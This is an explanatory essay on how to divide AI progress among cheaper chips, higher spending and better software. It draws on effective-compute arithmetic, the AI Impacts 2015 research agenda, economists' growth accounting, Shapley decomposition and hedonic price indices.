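# Measuring how much hardware and software contribute to AI progress

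## The question, the terms and the AI Impacts research agenda

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved for several reasons. Chips do more calculations per dollar, companies spend far more on chips, and researchers have found methods and assembled data that get more out of each calculation. These changes came in the same years and often from the same laboratories, so it takes some work to separate their contributions. Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how much of a country's growth came from adding machines and how much from using them better. In 2015 AI Impacts, a nonprofit organisation that works on AI forecasting, published an early plan of the research needed to do this for AI in *Research topic*, a web page on hardware, software and AI.

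### Training, compute and scaling laws

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, or parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training a network and using it afterward both take compute, meaning an amount of calculation. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Heim's essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶,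 nearly 1,400 times as much.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare systems built years apart. Scaling laws concern a different quantity, the network's average error on the task it trained on; for a language model, that task is predicting the next piece of text. Researchers train many networks of different sizes and fit a formula to the results. In a simple version the error is

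L = E + k / Cᵇ

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and b are constants that come out of the fit. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent.

This kind of error tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, while benchmark scores often change erratically. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers did not know what a given fall in error implied for performance on future tasks. "The same performance" can therefore mean the same error or the same benchmark score, and an estimate of software's contribution may depend on which the estimator picks.

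### Hardware progress, spending and software progress

Hardware progress means more compute per dollar from better or cheaper machines. Growth in spending means more dollars. Software progress means reaching the same performance with less compute, through better algorithms, training methods or data. Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress", though strictly that name fits only the part due to algorithms and training methods. Effective compute puts everything on one scale:

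effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

The first two factors multiply to give training compute, and the third counts the efficiency gained from software since some reference date.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million on a training run when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much and the laboratory spends $38 million, so its next run uses about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, its researchers have learned to reach any given performance with a third of the compute, so the new run is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. Effective compute has grown nearly fifteenfold, which is the product of a factor of 3.8 from spending, 1.3 from hardware and 3 from software.

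These rates are close to published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives growth of about 1.3× a year for FLOP per dollar and about 3× for algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, at 5× a year. Dividing 5 by 1.3 gives spending growth of about 3.8× a year, close to the 3.7× that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses for laboratories' spending on compute.

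Growth in training compute is thus a very poor measure of hardware progress. Over five years at these rates, training compute grows about 3,100-fold, while compute per dollar grows less than fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply, better and cheaper chips account for about a tenth of the growth in effective compute, software about two fifths, and spending the remaining half. The software share is the least certain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth in training compute at about 5× a year, but gives a range of 2× to 6× for algorithmic efficiency, which would put software's share between 30 and 53 per cent.

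This shakiness arises because software progress has to be inferred from what systems achieve, whereas training compute can, at least in principle, be counted from chips and hours. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) draws the same contrast and raises the harder problem that some software gains may appear only at large scale. If so, the third factor in the formula depends on the other two, and a clean split into separate contributions is partly a convention.

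The hardware factor is also hard to define precisely. Data sheets give a chip's peak speed, but Heim stresses that real training runs reach only a fraction of it, called the utilization, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other. If better programming raises utilization from, say, 30 to 40 per cent, the same machine delivers a third more compute. Anyone who measures delivered FLOP per dollar would then mistake a software improvement for a hardware one. Measured hardware progress also depends on the number format. When Nvidia replaced its V100 chip with the A100, it doubled the speed of the specialised circuits for neural networks but barely raised the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A price series based on 32-bit arithmetic would miss most of what AI laboratories gained from the change.

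### Why the split matters

AI Impacts considered the question important because many people base their predictions of advanced AI on hardware trends, while others refuse to. If cheaper computing is the main cause of progress, forecasters should study chip prices and the physics and economics of chip-making. If better software is the main cause, chip prices are of little use, and forecasters should look at how quickly researchers find better methods.

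Spending cannot grow indefinitely. A budget that grows 3.8-fold a year is nearly 800 times as large after five years, and Heim notes that forecasters often assume a limit of about 1 per cent of GDP. The more of the past trend came from better hardware, the longer the trend can continue before spending reaches that limit. The largest training runs also cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year, half the rate for those runs.

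The answer also matters to regulators. Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large training runs, but software progress lowers the compute a dangerous system needs. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes under 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover smaller training runs from the start or expand to include them over time. It also points out that finding better algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. That prospect would matter more if software accounts for a large share of AI progress.

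### The agenda of 2015

The AI Impacts page has no date. In the organisation's *Research problems* archive, it appears between a post from 11 February 2015 and AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), published on 25 February, so it almost certainly dates from those two weeks.

AI Impacts divided the subject into three questions. The first is whether plenty of hardware can make up for a shortage of software, and vice versa, or whether a given AI capability needs a certain amount of both. The second is how much a small improvement in each one raises performance. The third is whether the two progress independently or whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software. AI Impacts then listed nine projects, each with a rough estimate of the hours it would take and a rating of its value out of ten.

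| Question | Project | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence in kind | Evaluate qualitative models of how hardware, software and AI relate | 30 | 5 |
| Effect of small improvements | Search for natural experiments that pair modern hardware with early software, or the reverse | 80 | 7 |
| Effect of small improvements | Apply a modern understanding of software to early hardware | 2,000 | 9 |
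| Effect of small improvements | Apply an early understanding of software to modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
| Effect of small improvements | Measure the effects of hardware and software in existing performance records | 100 | 8 |
| Effect of small improvements | Interview AI researchers on the relative importance of the two | 20 | 7 |
| Interaction | Find natural experiments in which hardware stayed constant and then jumped | 80 | 4 |
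| Interaction | Interview researchers on whether hardware affects software research | 20 | 7 |
| Interaction | Consider plausible models of the interaction | 10 | 5 |

In the highest-rated project, an AI researcher would take a benchmark problem from, for example, the 1980s and solve it again on 1980s hardware, using everything the field has learned since. Any gain over the original result would come from software, provided that the researcher puts in about as much effort as the original team did, so AI Impacts suggested choosing a problem for which that effort is on record. In the companion project, someone with only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks would try to match current results on a modern machine. Because it is difficult to find a person who knows that little, AI Impacts proposed students, "if their education is incomplete in the right ways".

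A natural experiment makes the same comparison without a re-enactment, using existing cases that pair old with new. If a very small modern chess program beats an old one that ran on similar hardware, the difference is roughly due to software. Such cases take less work than a re-enactment but are harder to interpret, because nobody controlled what else differed.

Estimating the contributions from existing records takes more arithmetic. For the board game Go, one measures how much a single program improves on faster machines, uses that to estimate how much of the best programs' improvement over many years faster machines would explain, and credits the rest to software. AI Impacts saw a weakness in this method, since the effect of one doubling of hardware may not hold over ten doublings, and an old program cannot always use a new machine without being redesigned. In a companion list, AI Impacts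 proposed a similar project that would compare successive versions of software on chess or on SAT solving (finding values that make a logical formula true).

AI Impacts called its value ratings ordinal and intuitive, and "unworthy of being taken very seriously". Its hours are also very rough guesses, based on the size of project it would have chosen. The ratings give only an order, so a 9 may be worth a little more than a 7 or a hundred times more. Dividing value by hours is therefore an unreliable way to compare projects, though it would make an interview study worth about 78 times as much per hour as re-solving an old problem. The estimates do show that most of the labour is in the two re-enactments, which account for 4,000 of the 4,340 hours. A small organisation could try everything else on the list in about two months of one person's time.

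In hindsight, the agenda should have included a project to separate the effect of more expensive projects from that of cheaper chips. It counts a big budget as hardware, listing "early projects with very large hardware budgets" among its examples of natural experiments. Spending is now the largest factor in the growth of training compute, so this distinction has become one of the first that a forecaster needs. The agenda also has no project on data, although its opening paragraph mentions bigger and better training sets as a source of progress.

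### Later lists of questions

Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel which research on AI forecasting should come first. They used the Delphi technique, a method from the RAND Corporation in which organisers question experts separately, report the pooled answers back and then ask again. Of 32 people invited, 15 answered four open questions about the field. The organisers merged duplicates, grouped the rest and circulated a summary for anonymous comment, and received only two minor comments. Twelve of the 15 then scored the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

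In the open round, the most common suggestions concerned what the organisers called the "AI production function", meaning a close quantitative look at the inputs to AI and a critical look at measures of its output. The scores showed a somewhat different pattern.

| Item | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Questions (average of all)* | 3.83 | 3.35 |
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
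| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions and targets matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Which indicators (compute, talent, investment and others) are most useful | 4.10 | 3.89 |
| How to model AI progress | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| *Methods (average of all)* | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 |
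| Extrapolation of trends | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Immersive observation of AI laboratories | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Expert elicitation | 3.38 | 3.75 |

The experts wanted good indicators of the inputs, but rated building a model from them slightly below average. They were also less enthusiastic than AI Impacts about expert elicitation, which covers interviews and surveys, and rated its importance below average.

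The exact order of the ranking matters little. Between seven and eleven people scored most questions, and their answers varied enough to make an average uncertain by about 0.3 points. That could reorder the middle of the table but probably not lift modelling to the top. Only six people scored hybrid methods. The panel was also fairly close-knit. When the organisers announced *Forecasting AI Progress* on the web forum LessWrong, they described most of the 15 panellists as members of that community. Still, the study contains at least one concrete proposal directly relevant to separating inputs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested forecasting scores on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, from only the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset. Such a test would show how well measured inputs predict performance without appealing to better algorithms.

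Heim's 2021 list comes closer to the missing distinction. He described it as questions noted down during other work, "not a research agenda or anything close to it", and starred the ones he thought more important. In one starred question, he asks how much of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and how much from more powerful hardware. He guessed that hardware performance was improving faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4× a year. At least for performance per dollar, the later figure of 1.3× a year is slower than that, so higher spending would account for more of the growth in compute. In other starred questions, he asks which measures of chip performance are the most informative, which new kinds of computing to monitor, and whether AI that helps design chips could set up a feedback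 loop.

Anyone measuring these contributions will run into several of his unstarred questions. He asked whether buying more compute always means hiring more engineers to use it. If it does, spending on chips understates the cost of the extra compute. On software, he wanted newer data on how much compute it takes to match an old result, and the same measurement on a different benchmark. He also noticed a bias in the existing method. Researchers measure how long a modern network takes to reach an older network's accuracy, but its designers tuned it for its final score, not for reaching that earlier accuracy quickly. If they had tuned it for the older target, it would get there with less compute, and the estimate of software progress would rise.

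## How economists divide growth among its causes

### Production functions and the residual

Economists usually divide a country's growth with a production function, a formula that gives output as a function of inputs. A common version is

Q = A × F(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the efficiency with which the economy uses them. If A rises by 1 per cent, the same machines and workers produce 1 per cent more. Nobody can observe A directly. In 1957, however, the economist Robert Solow showed how to calculate its growth from ordinary statistics on output, inputs and prices. Economists call this method growth accounting.

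The first step is to rewrite the formula in growth rates. For small changes,

growth of Q = growth of A + (eK × growth of K) + (eL × growth of L)

Here eK is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage change in output when capital rises by 1 per cent and labour stays fixed. The elasticity for labour is eL. Elasticities are hard to observe too, so Solow used prices to find them. A competitive firm hires workers until the last one adds only enough output to cover the wage. If the whole economy works this way, labour's elasticity equals the share of national income that goes to workers, and capital's equals the share that goes to the owners of capital. Subtracting each input's growth, multiplied by its share, from the growth of output leaves the growth of A, which is called the residual or the growth of total factor productivity.

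Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, gives official figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996. Output grew by 3.4 per cent a year, capital by 3.7 and labour by 1.4. The figures imply an income share of about 35 per cent for capital, so capital contributed 1.3 percentage points of annual output growth and labour 0.9. The remaining 1.2 points, about a third of the growth, are the residual.

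In 1956 Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". It includes everything that raises output without raising measured inputs, such as better technology, better management and economies of scale, as well as errors in the statistics. Hulten cites a 1981 paper in which Prucha and Nadiri broke down the residual of the American electrical machinery industry. They attributed 35 per cent of the industry's 1.99 per cent annual productivity growth to technical innovation, 42 per cent to economies of scale and 21 per cent to the costs of adjusting inputs. Treating the whole residual as technology in this case would overstate technology's contribution almost threefold.

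The residual also leaves some technology out. Researchers' salaries and the cost of their equipment are already counted in L and K, so A measures only the improvements that nobody paid for.

Solow's use of prices is a further weakness. A rise in demand for a product, or in the supply of workers, should not move the residual, because neither changes how efficiently firms produce. Yet *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that the residual fails this test in a great many industries. The main causes appear to be increasing returns and market power. A firm that can charge well above its costs does not pay its inputs the full value of what they add, so income shares no longer approximate elasticities well.

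### Better measurement and a smaller residual

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) proposed that the residual would almost disappear if economists measured inputs and outputs properly. They started with a conventional estimate for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected it in stages.

| Estimate after each correction | Residual, per cent a year | Share of output growth due to inputs |
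|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 1.60 | 52% |
| Better weights for combining different goods and inputs | 1.49 | 54% |
| Better prices for buildings and equipment | 1.41 | 61% |
| Allowance for how intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 | 72% |
| Weighting types of capital by what their services cost | 0.58 | 83% |
| Weighting workers by education | 0.10 | 97% |

The correction to building prices is typical. The national accounts had measured these prices by what builders paid for labour and materials, which rose 50 per cent between 1947 and 1959. An index of the price of finished construction rose only 26 per cent. The official figures had therefore counted part of the growth in the quantity of building as inflation. Jorgenson and Griliches also used data on electric motors in factories to estimate how much each machine was used, and assumed that the trend was the same in the rest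 of the economy.

They thought that people accumulate knowledge much as they accumulate machines, by paying for it, and that the returns to research are comparable to those on other investments. They did not conclude that knowledge was unimportant.

The result was less robust than the last row of the table suggests. When Jorgenson and Griliches started in 1953 instead of 1945, inputs explained 79 per cent of growth, and a residual of 0.72 per cent a year remained. They called their treatment of utilization the study's most serious weakness, and the economist Edward Denison attacked it. According to Hulten, Denison found that much of the gap between their results and his own came from the choice of years and the adjustment based on electricity use, and that without these the residual was far from zero. By 1994 Griliches had moved closer to Denison's position. *Productivity, R&D, and the Data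 Constraint* (Griliches, 1994) described a consensus that measurement errors mattered but could not explain away the residual.

Griliches also gave an example from computing that is a warning for AI. Until 1986, the American national accounts treated computer prices as constant. The official index that replaced this assumption fell by about 15 per cent a year or more, and this revision alone produced about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. It also made computer manufacturers look more productive than they were, because the statisticians had not made a similar adjustment to the price of the semiconductors these firms bought. They therefore missed much of the improvement in these inputs, which was counted in the residual instead.

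### The same accounts for AI

In the AI version, training compute replaces capital and labour, and software efficiency replaces A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as the output of a production function with these two inputs.

The accounting is easier than for a country, because a doubling of software efficiency is worth exactly as much as a doubling of compute. Both have an elasticity of 1 in effective compute, and there is no need to infer elasticities from prices. With training compute growing 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, the logarithms are

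ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 3 = 1.10, which add up to ln 15 = 2.71

Compute's share is 1.61 / 2.71, or 59 per cent, and software's is 41 per cent. Measured in doublings, compute contributes 2.3 of the 3.9 in a year and software contributes 1.6. If software efficiency grew 10× a year instead, faster than any of the estimates quoted earlier, the shares would be 41 per cent for compute and 59 per cent for software.

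If capability depends only on effective compute, the product of compute and efficiency, each factor's share of progress does not depend on how one scores capability. Benchmarks differ in how sharply they respond to effective compute, but on any one of them, doubling compute has the same effect as doubling efficiency.

However, software progress is still a residual when researchers infer it from performance, so it includes any errors in measuring compute. For example, if performance implies that effective compute grew 15×, a researcher who counts 5× from training compute will attribute the remaining 3× to software. If the count missed a 20 per cent improvement in compute, perhaps because faster connections between chips kept them busier, then compute actually grew 6× and software only 2.5×. Software's share falls from 41 to 34 per cent. Jorgenson and Griliches made this kind of correction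 for factories.

Their point about the cost of knowledge also applies to AI. The formula for effective compute includes what a laboratory spends on a training run but leaves out its researchers' salaries and the compute they used to develop the method, so software progress appears to cost nothing. An estimate of how much AI progress money has bought would have to count much of the software share as a return on research spending.

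### The hardware-software indifference curve

Growth accounting describes the path growth has already taken. Working out what would have happened with other combinations of hardware and software requires a picture of the whole production function. Grace (2015) drew one for AI Impacts in *How AI timelines are estimated*, with the level of hardware on one axis, the level of software on the other, and a curve joining all the combinations that give the same performance. AI Impacts calls this an indifference curve, but economists would call it an isoquant, since indifference curves normally describe what consumers want.

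Grace gives an example from the board game Go. A strong program, MoGo, with enough hardware to run 64 simulations, reached the same rating as a weaker program, FatMan, with enough to run 1,024. FatMan probably used less than 16 times as much hardware, because each of its simulations probably took less computing than MoGo's.

Many forecasters of human-level AI implicitly used a different model, in which it arrives once hardware and software each reach a fixed level. They estimated how much computation the brain does, found the year in which that much would become affordable, and added some time for the software. If hardware and software can substitute for each other, the brain's amount of computation is not a minimum. Engineers would need less if their methods were better than evolution's and more if they were worse. Chess programs, for example, reached human level long before computers matched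 common estimates of the brain's computation.

The shape of the curve determines how useful the brain comparison is. If it takes much more sophisticated software to replace a little hardware, human-level AI should arrive at roughly the same level of hardware regardless of software. If the curve has the opposite shape, the amount of hardware is little help in predicting the date. In a follow-up post, Grace (2015) described the two extremes. The brain may use simple methods that anyone with enough hardware could soon reproduce, or it may depend on undiscovered methods that only enormous amounts of hardware could replace. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either shape, and had seen data on parts of such curves only for chess and Go.

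AI Impacts found the model plausible but listed five ways it could fail. Hardware and software may not be measurable enough for a given "level" of each to produce a stable level of performance. Performance may depend heavily on other things, such as the training data or the particular kind of hardware. Different problems and different measures of performance may behave differently. The curves may exist but be too irregular to be worth reasoning about. Finally, the model assumes that a field can combine any hardware up to today's best with any software up to today's best, so the available combinations form a rectangle that expands over time. The real shape could be much more complicated, since a method written for thousands of chips may be useless on a single old machine.

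There is already evidence that the measured pace of software progress depends on how performance is measured. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) includes a chart from a study of image recognition in which the time it takes for the required compute to halve varies by a factor of ten, depending on the performance level chosen. Ho also compares language models' prediction error, which fell fairly steadily, with the length of text they could handle, which grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply. Software progress would look much more abrupt if measured by text length than by prediction error.

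Data is a more basic problem because it is a third input. A chart that divides progress between hardware and software must either count better data as better software, as the broad definition of software progress does, or hold data fixed. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different curves.

### Substitutes, complements and joint gains

The curvature of an isoquant shows how easily one input can replace another. Perfect substitutes give a straight line, because a unit of one always replaces the same amount of the other. Strict complements give a right angle, because extra hardware is useless without the software to match. The Cobb-Douglas function lies between these cases. Its inputs multiply and each has a constant elasticity, as in effective compute.

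The difference becomes clear if compute and software both start at 1 and rise to 5 and 3.

| Relationship | Output | Only compute rises | Only software rises | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Average of the two | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Cobb-Douglas | Square root of their product | 2.24 | 1.73 | 3.87 |
| Strict complements | The smaller of the two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

With perfect substitutes, the gains add, so if compute brings 2 units and software brings 1, together they bring 3. With Cobb-Douglas, the gains multiply (2.24 × 1.73 = 3.87), so taking logarithms separates the two contributions. With strict complements, improving one input alone achieves nothing, so all of the progress would have disappeared without either better software or more compute.

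A single formula covers all of these cases:

Y = [a × Cʳ + (1 − a) × Sʳ]^(1/r)

Here C is compute, S is software and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. At r = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, as r approaches 0 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as r becomes very negative the inputs approach strict complements. Even a slightly negative r limits how far increasing one input alone can raise output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the formula to AI research, with researchers and compute as the inputs. At r = −0.2, an unlimited supply of researchers with a fixed amount of compute would speed up progress by a factor of only about 30. With equal weights, the researchers' term falls to zero, which leaves 0.5 to the power −5, or 32.

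When inputs interact, software's share of progress may have no unique value. Suppose an old program solves 20 benchmark problems on an old machine and 30 on a new one, while a new program solves 40 on the old machine and 80 on the new one. Upgrading both adds 60 problems. If the software is upgraded first, it adds 20 and the hardware then adds 40, so software gets a third of the credit. If the hardware is upgraded first, it adds 10 and the software then adds 50, so software gets 83 per cent. Both calculations are correct. They differ, even with error-free measurements, because the two upgrades together add 30 more problems than the sum of their separate effects, and each calculation credits those 30 to whichever upgrade comes second.

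Shapley decomposition is one convention for dividing a gain among the inputs that produced it. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group whose members contribute jointly. It averages what each input adds across every possible order of adding them. Suppose better software alone adds 20, better hardware alone adds 10, and the two together add 60. Software adds 20 when counted first and 50 when counted second, an average of 35. Hardware adds 10 when counted first and 40 when counted second, an average of 25. The shares are therefore 58 and 42 per cent of the whole gain, and the extra 30 from combining the two is split evenly.

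The even split is a rule of fairness, not a fact about the machines. Shapley shares also depend on how one groups the inputs. Suppose an AI system is useless unless a laboratory has all three of better chips, a bigger budget and better software. Each then gets a third of the credit. Combining chips and budget into a single input, "compute", raises software's share to a half. The choice of scale also matters, though less in the benchmark example, where using logarithms of the scores changes software's share from 58 to 60 per cent.

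Even a fair division of past gains can be a poor guide to future ones. In the strict-complements row of the table, compute has reached 5 and software 3. Shapley's rule credits each with half of the progress so far, but more compute would now add nothing, while more software would add a lot. Cunningham and colleagues also note that elasticities can fall as AI develops, if data, human labour or some kind of compute becomes a bottleneck. Forecasters need future elasticities, which they may not be able to get from historical shares.

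Effective compute avoids the problem of order only if software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Ho asks which is larger: the increase in compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024, or the saving when 2024 algorithms match those of 2020. The first comparison involves more compute than the second, so the answers differ if the improvements depend on scale. If a year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 at the smaller scale and 10 at the larger one, and training compute grew 5×, software's share for that year would be 41 per cent measured at the smaller scale and 59 per cent at the larger.

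### Biased technical change

In Solow's formula, a rise in A makes capital and labour more productive in the same proportion. Real inventions often favour one input, which economists call biased technical change. A more general formula is

Q = F(a × K, b × L)

where a and b are the separate efficiencies of capital and labour. As Hulten shows, the residual is then the average of their growth rates, weighted by income shares. Let a grow by 1 per cent a year and b by 3. If workers receive 65 per cent of income, the residual is 2.3 per cent. If their share falls to 55 per cent, it is 2.1. Measured productivity growth has slowed although inventors are improving both kinds of efficiency as quickly as before.

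For AI, the equivalent distinction is between software that saves compute, such as a faster way of doing the same calculations, and software that saves data, such as a method that learns more from each example. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is of the second, "data-augmenting" kind. How much compute a data-saving method is worth depends on how much unused text a laboratory has. A laboratory with plenty might get the same benefit with little extra compute by training on more of it, while one that is running out of good text would need an enormous increase in compute, if it could get the same benefit at all. When a researcher expresses both kinds of progress as one multiplier on compute, the multiplier therefore partly reflects how scarce data was at the time.

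Bias also makes it risky to add up yearly estimates, a problem Hulten calls path dependence. If an economy moves from one state to another and comes back by a different route, a productivity index calculated step by step may not return to its starting value. Similarly, two laboratories could begin and end with identical models, data and compute but record different totals for software progress because one expanded its data first and the other its compute.

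### Inputs that respond to efficiency

Researchers can estimate elasticities statistically, by comparing firms or years with different inputs, instead of taking them from income shares. This is attractive for AI, where no income shares exist for compute and software. But efficient firms often choose to use more inputs, and Hulten warns that the estimates can be biased because inputs depend partly on output.

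A small example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose output is A × √X, where A is efficiency and X is the only input. The true elasticity is 0.5, so with A fixed, four times the input gives twice the output. Two firms face the same prices, but one has twice the A of the other. The more efficient firm maximizes profit by using four times as much input, and it produces four times as much output. A researcher who cannot see A finds that output rises in proportion to input and estimates an elasticity of 1. Efficiency then appears to explain none of the difference in output, although it accounts for half of it on a logarithmic scale.

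Similarly, an AI laboratory with a better training method has more reason to pay for a very large run, so the models with the most compute may also have the best software. A comparison across models would then overstate compute's contribution. Parker Whitfill has raised this objection to estimates based on records of language models. A comparison can also understate compute's contribution if laboratories use better methods to reach a fixed target with less compute.

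Comparing years instead of laboratories does not solve the problem. If compute and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, performance improves smoothly, and a large effect of compute fits the record as well as a small one.

Economists have two main remedies. One is to model the firm's choice explicitly. In *Production Functions in Manufacturing*, Griliches considered this approach, assuming that firms maximise profit with random deviations, but it gave unreasonable coefficients and very large standard errors. The other is to use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the input without affecting efficiency. For AI, a sudden chip shortage might work if it reduced a laboratory's compute without affecting its methods. This condition is hard to meet, since a laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

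## What prices show about hardware and AI services

Prices avoid some of these difficulties. If the price of a fixed amount of computing halves, a laboratory can buy twice as much with the same budget, and we can know this without estimating an elasticity. But holding the amount fixed is hard, because this year's computers and AI models are rarely the same as last year's.

### Pricing a product that keeps improving

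One of the two main methods statisticians use to measure price changes is the matched-model index, which averages the changes in individual products' prices from one period to the next. It compares each product only with itself, but a new product cannot enter the comparison until its second period, so the index misses whatever buyers gain by switching to it.

A hedonic index uses a regression to work out how much buyers pay for quality. Zvi Griliches made the method well known in 1961 with a study of American cars, in which he related list prices to horsepower, weight and length, among other features. In 1967 Gregory Chow applied it to mainframe computers. He related their monthly rents to memory size and to the speed of multiplication and memory access, and found that the rent for a given quality fell by about 20 per cent a year in the early 1960s. A simple version of the regression is

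log(price) = a + b × log(quality) + d

where b is the percentage by which the price rises when quality rises by 1 per cent, and d takes a separate value for each year. The change in d from one year to the next is the change in price at constant quality.

Suppose that only speed matters and that a shop sells three computers each year.

| Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|
| Speed 1, $100 | Speed 4, $200 (the same machine as in year 1) |
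| Speed 4, $200 | Speed 16, $200 (new) |
| Speed 16, $400 | Speed 64, $400 (new) |

Only one computer is on sale in both years, and its price did not change, so a matched-model index shows no change. Fitting the regression to all six prices gives b = 0.375. The average price (a geometric mean) rose by 26 per cent, but the average speed quadrupled, which corresponds to a 68 per cent higher price at this value of b. Dividing 1.26 by 1.68 gives 0.75, so the price of a computer of a given speed fell by 25 per cent.

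However, the old computer is a bad buy in year 2, when the same $200 would get a machine four times as fast. If the statistician leaves the old computer out, b becomes 0.5 and the price of a given speed falls by 50 per cent. The same shop's prices can therefore show a fall of 0, 25 or 50 per cent, depending on the statistician's choices. Similar choices explain much of the disagreement over AI prices.

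Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured microprocessors by their benchmark scores and found that the official American price index, which matched models, understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the list prices of existing chips (cited in Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*).

### Two centuries of computing costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared a clerk doing sums by hand, a mechanical calculator and a modern computer on one scale. He could do this because he measured each machine by the standard operations it could perform, such as additions and multiplications, rather than by its components. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard used.

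Almost all of this came after a break in the trend around the Second World War. In a 2001 draft, Nordhaus estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2 per cent a year. From 1940 to 2001, it grew by 55 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 400 billion. His performance-based prices also fell much faster than the official ones.

### Cheaper chips, more spending and longer runs

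AI chips are improving more slowly than computers did in those six decades. In 2024 Robi Rahman of Epoch AI estimated that the chips' performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year, which matches the 1.3× in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for energy efficiency is about 40 per cent a year. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for models that run on personal computers. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, which leaves 1.7 for the chips, or about 1.3× a year.

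A rate of 1.3× is close to the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, which, as Heim recounts in *Transformative AI and Compute*, had FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or growing 1.32× a year. Cotra also sketched how a 144-fold gain might occur over roughly 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and designs specialised for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper chips, as manufacturers spread their research costs over longer-lived designs, buyers kept chips for longer, and production grew in scale. Compute could therefore keep getting cheaper for some time after chip designs had stopped improving.

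For a laboratory that pays for chips by the hour,

training compute = spending per hour × hours × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs for notable models had lengthened by about 1.2× a year since 2010. If frontier runs lengthened at the same rate while training compute grew 5× a year, spending per hour must have grown by 5 / (1.3 × 1.2), or 3.2× a year.

| Source of growth | Factor a year | Share of growth, on a logarithmic scale |
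|---|---|---|
| More FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 16% |
| Longer runs | 1.2× | 11% |
| More spending per hour | 3.2× | 72% |

A laboratory pays for every hour of a run, so longer runs also count as spending, and the last two rows together make up the 3.8× a year given earlier. Run length has the nearer limit of the two because chips and methods improve while a run is under way. Beyond some length, a laboratory would do better to start later with newer ones.

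Direct estimates of training cost provide a check on the estimate from chip prices. Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5× a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Dividing the 5× annual growth in training compute by 3.5 gives 1.43× a year for FLOP per dollar, which raises the chips' share of that growth to 22 per cent. The two estimates may cover different models and years, and laboratories have gained from faster number formats that a chip-price series can miss. By either estimate, spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in training compute.

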